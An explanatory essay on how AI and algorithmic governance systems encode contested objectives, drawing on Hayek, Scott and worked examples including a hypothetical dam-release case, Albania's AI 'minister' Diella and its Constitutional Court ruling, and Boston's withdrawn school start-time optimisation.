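# Whose values an AI-run governance system should serve when stakeholders disagree

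## The objective of a governing system and three ways to disagree about it

A governing system is an AI system or algorithm whose outputs decide, or largely decide, who gets public resources and permissions and who bears public burdens. The simplest kind is a scoring formula. A clerk enters a few facts about a household, the formula returns a number, and every household below some cut-off gets a grant. More elaborate kinds include statistical models that predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant on bail will offend again, and optimisers, which search many possible timetables or water schedules for the one with the best score. The most elaborate kind is the AI agent, a program that takes a goal and works towards it by itself through a series of steps, such as reading applications, asking for missing documents and making payments. The simpler kinds are already common in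 government. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* repeats an estimate that one in three British local authorities use algorithms or machine learning for decisions such as those on welfare claims.

Every governing system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise, including the weights on the parts of that quantity. A stakeholder is anyone who pays for the system, runs it, uses it or is affected by its decisions, and stakeholders often want different objectives. They also disagree about how to measure and model the problem, how far to trust what people on the spot know, and how much to give up to avoid a possible disaster. These three kinds of disagreement can change the system's choice just as a disagreement about goals can, and in practice they get mixed up with it.

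### Why somebody has to write the goal down

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on its objective. Coyle gives the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Politicians who want to save jobs and politicians who want the money back can agree on the same eligibility rules without resolving their disagreement. Similarly, people who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines. Compromises, she writes, "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". But once politicians automate the loan decisions, somebody has to specify the objective, which could be jobs saved, repayments, or some weighting of the two.

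Coyle's main case is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped the exams. Teachers had submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching the school's grades from earlier years, so a brilliant pupil was marked down if the school had a poor record. It left out small classes because they had too few observations, so pupils at affluent private schools with small classes escaped being marked down. Thousands of pupils lost marks, many of them in state schools in low-income areas, and some of the best missed the grades they needed for their university places. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and awarded the teachers' predictions. The aim had been to prevent grade inflation, and nobody had intended to widen educational inequality. She thinks that statisticians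 might have warned of the consequences if the government had stated its aim publicly beforehand.

That last point favours explicit objectives, and Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, observe that having to state an objective may expose trade-offs that had been implicit. Coyle is less sure that exposing them will settle anything. Holding each school to its past grades was incompatible with being fair to each pupil, and publishing that fact would not have changed it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, focus on who ends up choosing. When stakeholders' values conflict and the terms are vague, the people who specify the system decide what the terms mean, often without the stakeholders present. Many uses of AI don't raise this problem because the parties want the same thing. A bank and its customers both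 want to stop fraud, and a patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis.

Newer systems that take instructions in ordinary words still face this difficulty. An official can tell an agent built on a language model to "share the water fairly", but the agent has to release a specific amount of water, and any amount trades one group's gain against another's at some rate. If nobody chose the rate, it comes from the training data and the wording of the prompt. Human officials also make trades at rates nobody chose, but they differ from one another and change their minds, and a person with a grievance can argue with them. A single system can apply much the same rate to everybody at once.

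### Totals, weights and constraints

The usual starting point for an objective is aggregate efficiency: the largest total benefit summed over everyone, whoever receives it. If g₁ is the first person's gain (negative for a loss), g₂ the second person's and so on, the system picks the option with the largest

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.

The attraction is that nobody's gain counts for more than anyone else's. The trouble is that a large loss to a few people disappears into a sum of small gains to many. A designer who finds that unacceptable can attach welfare weights. A welfare weight is the number by which one person's or group's gain or loss is multiplied before the total is taken, so the sum becomes

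w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

A weight of 2 on the poorest households means the system will give them one point even if others lose up to two in total. Maximizing aggregate efficiency means setting every weight to 1, which is as much a choice as any other weighting.

A constraint is a condition that every permitted decision must meet, however much breaking it would advance the objective. Coyle cites a model in which an algorithm for bail decisions could cut the US prison population by 40% with no rise in reoffending, but might also deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Some scholars answer that the designer can add a rule that equal proportions of different groups get bail, and that the algorithm would still do better than judges. That rule is a constraint because no number of correct predictions would justify breaking it, whereas under a welfare weight a large enough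 gain elsewhere would always outweigh the protected group's loss.

Somebody has to choose the weights and constraints. One way to do this is with a social choice rule, a procedure such as majority voting that turns many people's rankings of the options into one collective ranking or choice. There are several rival theories about whose values should count in such a procedure.

### What people on the spot know

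Local knowledge is what people in a particular place or job know about their circumstances that central data do not record. The classic argument for its importance predates AI and is about economic planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that if one mind held all the relevant facts and a complete set of preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory bits, to be used "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". On Hayek's account, then, a central planner lacks not only the facts but also knowledge of how important people's different ends are to them.

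Hayek accepted that experts have the scientific knowledge, but he argued that they lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock, or a steamer about to sail half empty. Statistics can't supply this knowledge, he argued, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change daily. The centre therefore has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". The nearest equivalent in a governing system is the override, a decision by a human on the spot to depart from the system's output.

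Hayek also saw that the man on the spot knows little about anything beyond his surroundings. Hayek's remedy was the price system. If a new use for tin appears or a source of tin fails, the price rises and tin users economise without needing to know which has happened. Users of tin's substitutes economise too, and hardly anyone knows the cause.

Most of Hayek's examples are things that a person could report if asked. The shipper knows which hold is half empty and could type it into a form. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, was after something harder to collect, the things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may even have quite the wrong idea of how he does it. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but have to learn to recognise a disease at the bedside. British police, Polanyi reports, used a file of 550 facial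 features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, and the result was still only one clue among others, though the same witness might pick the man out at once in a line-up. Polanyi allowed that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. The learner then still has to discover the knack of putting them together. If he is right, better forms and more sensors will capture much of what Hayek had in mind and less of this. (Whether machine learning can pick up from examples what the skilled person cannot state is, as Henry Farrell, in *High Modernism made our world*, says, an open question.)

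In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how such skill is destroyed when officials simplify a society so that they can measure and manage it from the centre. He called it mētis, a Greek word he used for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, such as how to farm a particular valley or navigate a particular river. His model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The state reduced its interest in a forest to a single number, the yearly revenue from timber. That number left out the leaves that villagers used as fodder and thatch, the bark they used for medicine, the kindling, and nearly all the plants and animals. Foresters then remade the forest to suit the number, planting one species, all of the same age, in straight rows. According to Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010),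 the new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. Then the soil that the old forest had built up was exhausted, growth fell steeply, and the uniform stands proved far more vulnerable to disease and storms.

The foresters hit their target for most of a century, and throughout that time the measured objective did not reflect the damage. Scott gives a smaller example of how people respond to a measure. France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, a fair proxy for size, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, which harmed their health for more than a century. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy, writing in Cato Unbound (2010), wrote that Hayek's planner fails because he lacks information, whereas Scott's planners reshape society until they can know much of what they need.

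Scott chose most of his cases because they were catastrophes, which limits what they prove. He also said that simplification leads to full disaster only when combined with an overconfident ideology of planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist. He opposed planning that shuts out local knowledge, but he gave examples of where the central view is useful. Several towns in Connecticut have a "Durham Road". The name suits the locals, but a dispatcher sending an ambulance to a crash on one of these roads needs to know it as Route 77. Nor did he think that local practice is always better. Long before vaccination, practitioners in India, China and elsewhere protected people from smallpox by infecting them with a mild case. The treatment killed between 1 and 3 percent of them, compared with the one or two in six who died in an epidemic. Jenner's vaccine, which began with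 a lead from a local girl, killed one in a thousand.

Hayek and Scott sound so alike on planning that the economist Brad DeLong, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), placed Scott's *Seeing Like a State* at the end of the Austrian school's long campaign against central planning, to which Hayek belonged. Scott rejected the association. He wrote in the book that large-scale capitalism standardises and simplifies as much as any state, except that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable. He also wrote that "in markets, money talks, not people", and that a price reduces quality to quantity.

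*Markets and Metis* (2024), an article in the journal *Critical Review*, traces the split between Hayek and Scott to several sources. Hayek praised prices for passing on only the "most essential" information, but this is itself a simplification. A shopper learns nothing from the price of eggs about how the hens live, so which information counts as essential is a political question. The two men also had different kinds of knowledge in mind. Hayek wanted people to make use of scattered facts, which prices help them do. Scott wanted know-how to survive, and competition can wipe out a traditional way of farming nearly as thoroughly as a decree can. Scott also saw large corporations as planners in their own right, while Hayek expected competition to weed out the badly organised ones. Scott granted that Hayek's case is strong for small producers in competitive markets. Much of their remaining disagreement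 is over the empirical question of whether markets stay that way.

### Precaution and method

Precaution means accepting a lower expected benefit to reduce the chance of serious or irreversible harm whose probability is poorly known. An ordinary expected total already includes the harm from a disaster, multiplied by its probability. Precaution gives that harm extra weight, for instance by ruling out any option whose chance of disaster exceeds some limit. The case for this is strongest when the probability is a guess. Scott draws the standard distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known and can go into a formula, and uncertainty, where they are not known. Planners call uncertainty deep when the parties cannot agree on the model of the system or on the probabilities of future conditions. Scott advises taking small steps in such situations. He quotes a description of Japanese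 engineers who control erosion by building a dam or two and waiting to see how the valley changes before they build the next. This approach works only if the first step can be undone. Critics of precaution reply that holding back also harms people, and philosophers have long argued over how to weigh that harm.

Methodological disagreement is dispute about which data, model, measure or standard of proof to use, as distinct from dispute about goals. Dobbe and colleagues give an example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, by loading it with arrest photographs and searching for members of Congress. The search wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon answered that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended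 for such a search and had not explained how they assembled their set of photographs. Both sides said that they cared about protecting people. But choosing a threshold is never purely technical, because a low one lets through more false matches and a high one misses more true ones, so whoever chooses it must judge which mistake is worse.

### A river with two plans

In a hypothetical case, a river authority uses an AI system to set the releases from a dam. The system must choose between two plans that affect 900 city households and 100 fishing households. Plan A sends more water to the city, while Plan B leaves more in the river. The authority measures the effects in points of benefit and assumes, for now, that a point is worth the same to everyone.

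| | Each city household (900) | Each fishing household (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, fishery survives | +10 | −20 | 7,000 |
| Plan A, fishery collapses | +10 | −80 | 1,000 |
| Plan B | +6 | 0 | 5,400 |

The authority's analysts know only the first and last rows. On those figures A wins easily. The city households could compensate the fishers for their losses and still come out ahead. Sharing 2,000 points among 900 households takes about 2.2 from each, which leaves them with 7.8 instead of the 6 they would get under B. But the objective doesn't require them to pay, because the total is 7,000 whether or not the fishers are compensated.

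The fishers say the −20 is wrong because it accounts only for a thinner catch. They argue that A will lower the river in the weeks when the fish spawn and destroy the fishery, so each household will lose 80 points. The middle row of the table depends on their local knowledge, since the authority's records cover licences and landings but don't show which gravel beds dry out first. But some of that knowledge may be tacit, as when an old fisherman is sure the run will fail and cannot say how he knows. The fishers also gain if the authority believes them. Scott points out that any outsider who depends on a local guide is open to manipulation because he has no independent source to check against.

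Call the chance that the fishers are right p. The expected total for plan A is then

(1 − p) × 7,000 + p × 1,000 = 7,000 − 6,000p,

which is higher than B's 5,400 as long as p is below 1,600/6,000, or about 27%. The value of p depends on method. Suppose that one team of biologists compares past catches with the river's average yearly flow and puts p at 5%. A then scores 6,700, and the system picks it. Another team models the flow in the spawning weeks alone and gets 40%, which brings A down to 4,600 and hands the choice to B. Nobody's goals have changed. The biologists need not agree on a figure either, since all that matters to an optimiser of the plain total is which side of 27% it falls. Two teams at 30% and 60% have a serious scientific dispute and no dispute about the plan.

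Suppose they settle on 20%. A's expected total is then 5,800, and a system that maximises the total chooses A. If the authority adds a precautionary constraint that no plan may carry more than a 10% chance of collapse, the system must choose B instead, assuming that B poses no danger to the fishery. This reduces the expected total by 400 points. The constraint changes the choice only when p is between 10% and about 27%, because below that range A is allowed and above it B has the higher total anyway. The reduction is largest just above 10%, at nearly 1,000 points.

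A welfare weight can also lead the authority to choose B. At p = 20%, each fishing household can expect to lose 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points, or 3,200 for all of them. If the authority counts the fishers' losses double, that becomes 6,400, and A falls to 2,600 while B stays at 5,400. Any weight above 1.125 would be enough to put B ahead. At double weight, the biology no longer affects the choice, because A would score only 5,000 even if the fishery were perfectly safe. A fisher who cannot win the argument about p therefore has good reason to argue about weights, while a city politician has good reason to keep the discussion on spawning.

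Other procedures would avoid this calculation. If each household votes for its own benefit, A wins a majority vote by 900 to 100, even if collapse is certain. In an auction, the city households would together pay up to 3,600 for A, because each gains 4 points from having A instead of B. Fishers who are convinced that A will ruin them would pay up to 8,000 to stop it, if they could find the money. The auction would spare the authority from working out p, which is roughly what Hayek admired about prices.

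## Albania's AI minister and the question of who sets its goals

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") would join his cabinet. Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) that Rama put Diella in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The state uses these contracts to buy goods, works and services, and awards most of them through tenders, in which firms submit competing bids. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public procurement is one of the main obstacles.

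The announcement left it unclear how much Diella would decide. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), described Diella's job as assessing each bid "independently and objectively". But El País, in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, quoted Rama as saying that he was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. Enio Kaso, the director of AI at the state agency that built Diella, similarly said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that responsibility would always stay with the human who accepts a suggestion.

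### Certificates and tenders

Diella was already in use when Rama made it a minister. Albania provides about 95% of its public services online through a portal called e-Albania, and the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) added a virtual assistant to the portal in late 2023. The assistant became Diella in January 2025. Since April 2025, Kaso said, citizens have been able to ask it for a marriage or family certificate and receive one with a digital seal within seconds.

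By the government's own figures, this part works. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces the avatar's video message for the launch of a new procurement model. According to the avatar's script, it had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue more than 160,000 sealed documents, or about one for every nineteen interactions. Version 4.0, then 17 days old, takes requests in ordinary language and was handling about 20,000 interactions a day.

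Issuing certificates involves little conflict over goals, because the applicant wants the certificate and the state has no reason to withhold it. The service can still fail to reach people. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, found a pensioner who had paid a private shop about $12 to print a family certificate that the state offers free online. Tenders involve more conflict, because firms compete for the same contract and the hospital or school that will use the goods may have different priorities from the treasury.

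The tender work has hardly begun. In 2025, Kaso planned for AI to help draft the terms of a tender, set the conditions bidders must meet, and estimate the maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data. A year later, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) that the project was "still in development". According to a September 2026 report in ABC Color, she said officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. BIRN concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. So nobody can yet measure whether Diella makes tenders less corrupt or cheaper, and its record with certificates is poor evidence either way.

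On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a plan for centralised procurement. State institutions will buy through a central purchasing operator, which next year's budget will cover for the first time, and AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Diella will manage a virtual file on every business, so firms will no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will focus on a range of procurement processes that he did not specify.

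He also changed the promise. "Contrary to what was said at the beginning", he said in remarks that Albeu published, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand. He expected that losing firms would want to see every page at first, and that people would later start to believe that the winners deserved to win. This claim is more modest than "100 percent" and easier to check. But a firm that reads every page can find out only whether officials and software followed the rules of the tender, not whether the rules themselves were wrong, for instance because they gave too little credit for durability.

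### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees. The decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025, appointed Rama and then his cabinet. Both made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for AI. The MPs argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution or in law, and had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

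The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 without ruling on whether the MPs were right, and published its reasons on 9 November. It can review legal rules in the abstract only if they are general, and these provisions were addressed only to the prime minister. They also created no new powers or bodies by themselves. The court can also settle disputes over which institution holds a power, but the MPs could bring one only if somebody had infringed a power of their own, and they had not identified any such infringement. Finally, as Albanian Daily News explained in *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the case involved no office-holder whose eligibility the judges could examine.

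That last point depends on what Diella is. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court describing it as an AI program that is not a real person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. Rules about who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The court called it an instrument for processing data in procurement. This reasoning protected the decrees, but it also left the title of minister without legal meaning. If Diella holds no office, then a human official with the legal power to award a contract has to be responsible for every award.

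The court then stated limits on any public use of AI. Powers come from the constitution and the law, and using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" them. According to Radio Nacional's (2026) summary of the ruling, public bodies need a clear and predictable legal basis, especially where the output may affect people's rights or obligations. They must provide human oversight, cybersecurity, protection of personal data and safeguards against discrimination, and must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The official or body that holds the power by law always remains responsible. Since the court did not reach the merits and no tender system was running, it did not apply these limits to anything. One judge who agreed with the outcome thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the provisions were not general rules. He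 warned that addressing questions the MPs had not raised might make it harder for others to bring those questions later.

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they held that the court should have decided the merits and struck the provisions down, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also held that the government could not defend the title as a matter of image, because presenting an AI system as a minister conflicts with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration are organised. Both sides agreed that a human must answer for each decision, but disagreed about whether a government may obscure this by calling the tool a minister.

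By the majority's reasoning, the official with the legal power to run a tender decides the goals of the tender system. Whether legal authority should settle whose values count is a question for political theory, but relying on it also has a practical weakness here. If an official accepts draft terms, conditions for bidders and a maximum price from a system somebody else built, the law makes him responsible for a choice whose weights he may never have seen. Staff at AKSHI chose those weights, or staff at the companies whose language models it uses did so when they decided how a model behaves in cases its instructions don't cover.

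### The agency behind the system

AKSHI is under investigation for rigging tenders. Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) alleges that senior AKSHI officials steered contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have charged two owners of technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has tested the allegations, and when IntelliNews published *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* in August 2026, prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted any of the accused.

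Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color also reported no sign of anyone using the platform for irregularities. The opposition nevertheless treats the case as proof that the project is a sham. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's group in parliament, told El País that no algorithm could solve the problem in a corrupt government. The opposition's claim goes further than the evidence, because even if every allegation were true, that would not show that Diella favours anyone.

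The allegations suggest where rigging can happen. Prosecutors suspect the same group of organising the abduction, in August 2025, of a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He has said that his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Even a system that scored bids perfectly would not detect such coercion, because a withdrawn complaint looks the same in the file whatever the reason for it. Similarly, if officials overpaid for years in rigged tenders, a maximum price estimated from those contracts will be too high, and the system will treat the inflated price as normal. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation whom OCCRP interviewed, thinks the main questions are who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

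### What a tender system should maximise

"Free of corruption" cannot be the whole objective. A lottery among bidders would be free of favouritism, but it would be a poor way to buy hospital beds. Kaso's main objective, to increase trust and transparency, also provides no basis for ranking bids. Avoiding favouritism works better as a constraint on how officials choose, and they still need a separate objective to rank the bids.

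Suppose three firms bid to supply a hospital with beds. The lowest price gets 100 points, and higher prices get proportionally fewer. Delivery times are scored the same way, and inspectors rate quality out of 100.

| | Price | Price score | Quality score | Delivery | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €720,000 | 100 | 50 | 12 weeks | 50 |
| Firm B | €900,000 | 80 | 90 | 10 weeks | 60 |
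| Firm C | €800,000 | 90 | 65 | 6 weeks | 100 |

If only price counts, A wins. If price and quality count equally, B wins with 85 points, against 77.5 for C and 75 for A. With weights of 40% on price and 30% each on quality and speed, C wins with 85.5. If A is the only local firm and the government gives local suppliers a 15-point bonus, A beats B even when price and quality count equally. No official has favoured any firm in these cases, and the arithmetic is correct in each.

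The stakeholders would choose different weights. The treasury cares most about price, while the nurses who will use the beds for ten years care about quality. Staff on a ward that is short of beds this winter want them fast. A mayor may want the local firm to win because it employs his voters. That can be legitimate industrial policy or favouritism, and no one can tell which from the bids alone. The EU limits preferences for domestic firms, so accession would turn part of this dispute over weights into one over constraints.

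A corrupt official can also use the weights to steer a contract. With price weight w and the rest on quality, A scores 50 + 50w and B scores 90 − 10w, so B wins whenever w is below two-thirds. An official who wants B to win, and can guess roughly what each firm will offer, only has to set the price weight at 60% before the tender opens. B then wins even if the AI assesses the bids impartially. A price ceiling can also decide the result, since a limit of €850,000 would exclude B before anyone looked at its beds. Setting weights and ceilings is among the stages Kaso wanted AI to help with, so his plan addressed a real weakness. But it moves the choice to whoever decides what the system should count as good terms.

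A fairly simple partial remedy is to fix and publish the weights for whole classes of purchase before any firm bids, so that nobody can tailor them to a friend's offer. The drawback is that a rule for all hospital beds does not account for what a particular ward needs.

### Discretion and the price of printer paper

Rama argues for taking choices away from officials because they may favor their relatives. He calls Albania "a country of cousins" and says that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffees and doesn't fear reprisals. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) offers evidence for this concern. It examines a Hungarian reform that let public buyers skip the open auction for contracts below a certain expected value and choose which firms to invite. Buyers set the expected values of many contracts just under the limit. Discretion raised prices and led to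 less productive firms winning.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works on either side of a similar threshold and found different results. Where buyers could choose whom to invite to bid, the same firms won more often, but the outcomes were no worse and may have been better. A buyer who keeps inviting one builder may be repaying a favour, or he may know which builder finishes on time, and software that flags repeat winners as suspicious will flag him in either case. Knowing which builder finishes on time is the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought a central authority could not collect.

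The best evidence on giving officials more freedom is an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the provincial government and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought ordinary supplies such as paper and pens for public offices, and a government auditor had to approve their purchases before payment. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One got more autonomy, which included cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the auditor could demand. A second could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third got both autonomy and bonuses, and a control group carried on as before. The researchers also recorded detailed features of each item so that they could compare the prices of similar goods.

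Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9% with no loss of quality. The bonuses had little effect on average. If the officers had mainly wanted to enrich themselves, looser control should have raised prices.

The effects differed sharply between auditors. Some auditors held back approvals until the end of the financial year, and autonomy lowered prices for the officers they oversaw. Where auditors approved purchases promptly, bonuses lowered prices but autonomy did not. A likely reason is that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for their money. The experiment shows that a check on officials can cost more than the losses it prevents when the people doing the checking are slow or have interests of their own. It doesn't show that officials should always have more freedom.

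How far this applies to Albania is debatable, because the allegations there concern roads and large software contracts. Paper and pens are easy to compare, and small purchases offer less to steal, so a result from stationery is weak evidence about those larger contracts. But most government offices buy a lot of stationery, and a central system would cover it too.

Earlier work also suggests that dishonesty may account for the smaller part of the waste in such purchases. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, compared what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods. They separated waste that benefits the official, as a bribe does, from waste that benefits nobody, such as overpaying through lack of skill or effort. The second kind made up 83% of the total they estimated. On those figures, a system that only removed corruption would leave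 most of the waste in place. The central administration also paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies did for equivalent goods, so centralising purchasing may not make it cheaper.

For Gjoni and the central purchasing operator, much therefore depends on where the delays are. An AI check that approves a routine order in minutes could bring Albania much of the benefit Punjab got from giving officers autonomy, without requiring more trust in the officers. If the check is one more approval that a school must wait for before it can pay for its paper, suppliers will probably charge more to cover the delay.

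## School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Boston's school district spends more per student on transport than any other in the United States, and transport takes up over a tenth of its $1 billion budget. The district saves money by staggering start times, so that one bus can serve a 7:30 school, then an 8:30 school, then a 9:30 one. The number of buses therefore depends on when the schools start. Nobody can work out the cost of changing one school's start time without replanning buses that serve several others.

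Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that the district never enforced its 1990 policy of rotating schools through the three start times every five years, and most schools kept the times they got in 1990. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer teenagers were also more likely than others to start before 7:30.

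The district wanted later starts for teenagers, a fairer distribution of times and lower bus costs. As *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* recounts, it launched a national competition in the winter of 2016, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team began with the bus routes alone. Staff had planned them by hand and used 650 buses, while the team's algorithm needed only 530 for the same start times. The district took 50 buses off the road in 2017. This change caused little conflict over goals, because it saved about $5 million and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

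### What the timetable algorithm minimised

The team then let the start times vary as well. The algorithm gives each possible timetable a total cost

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

and looks for the timetable with the lowest total. Each C measures how badly the whole timetable does on one goal, and the district chooses the weights. Some of these costs depend on one school at a time, such as a penalty for every high school that starts at 7:30. Others depend on pairs of schools. A pair gets credit if a bus can finish a trip for one school and begin a trip for the other with little waiting. The algorithm uses this credit as a stand-in for the number of buses, which would take too long to calculate for every timetable. Pairs can also represent fairness, as the squared difference between the average satisfaction of two groups of schools.

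The timetable must also give every school exactly one start time from a permitted list. The team could add local rules, such as one to stop large neighbouring high schools from sending all their students to the same transit stops at once.

The number of possible timetables grows exponentially with the number of schools, so the algorithm can't check them all. It starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats until it stops finding improvements. It can get stuck at a timetable that no small change improves, so the team ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. In tests on made-up districts, adjusting one school at a time worked nearly as well as adjusting many, given enough restarts.

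A natural goal was to match families' preferences as closely as possible. In the autumn of 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 to 7. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0, and the district decided to give parents twice as much weight as staff. People tended to prefer 8:00 to 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school. Satisfying them was also expensive, because a bus can't serve three schools that start at about the same time. Each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

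The district concluded that the average score meant little, since any schedule would have supporters and critics at every school. It kept a version of the score only for schools with many special-education students. Otherwise it relied on broader goals from a public consultation: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for special education, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms, all distributed equitably.

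### The plan and its withdrawal

The team explored tens of thousands of combinations of weights. Boston could have managed with as few as 450 buses if it had changed school start times. The plan the district chose would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

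The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times, and that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15. According to Jamaica Plain News, three schools in one neighbourhood would have started at least two hours earlier.

Parents of young children led the protests. Earlier start times meant earlier dismissals, so someone would have to look after these children from two in the afternoon. One father told the television station WHDH (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*) that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Others objected to the cost of after-school care. At one meeting a mother told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a press report reposted by the group QUEST Parents.

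The district said it had spent 18 months on outreach and held 17 meetings. But Roy Karp, a parent quoted in WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017), called the plan a "fait accompli". The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to rerun the computer program for any school. On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang dropped the plan for the coming year. He wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

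### Did better-off parents block a fairer timetable?

GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) describes Boston's superintendent, Tommy Chang, defending the plan for new start times to a mostly white group of parents. He told them that only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early. The district's survey had drawn fewer responses from schools with more disadvantaged students, and attendance at protest meetings may well have been skewed in the same way. Teenagers who would have got more sleep also had less reason to protest. Dimitris Bertsimas, whose MIT team developed the plan, later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", as K-12 Dive reported.

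But Chang's figures also show that the plan would have closed the gap by increasing early starts for all three groups, with the white share rising the most. The share of black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 would have risen from 31% to nearly half. A fairness measure based on the difference between groups can't detect this, since the difference is zero whether all groups do equally well or equally badly. White families opposed the plan, but so did others. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour.

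How much an early start harms a young child is uncertain. *Changing school start times*, a study that followed students through such a change, found that secondary students slept longer after moving to later starts. Its results supported earlier starts as an option for primary schools, but didn't establish how early is too early. The protesters' main complaints were about work and childcare, which research on children's sleep doesn't address.

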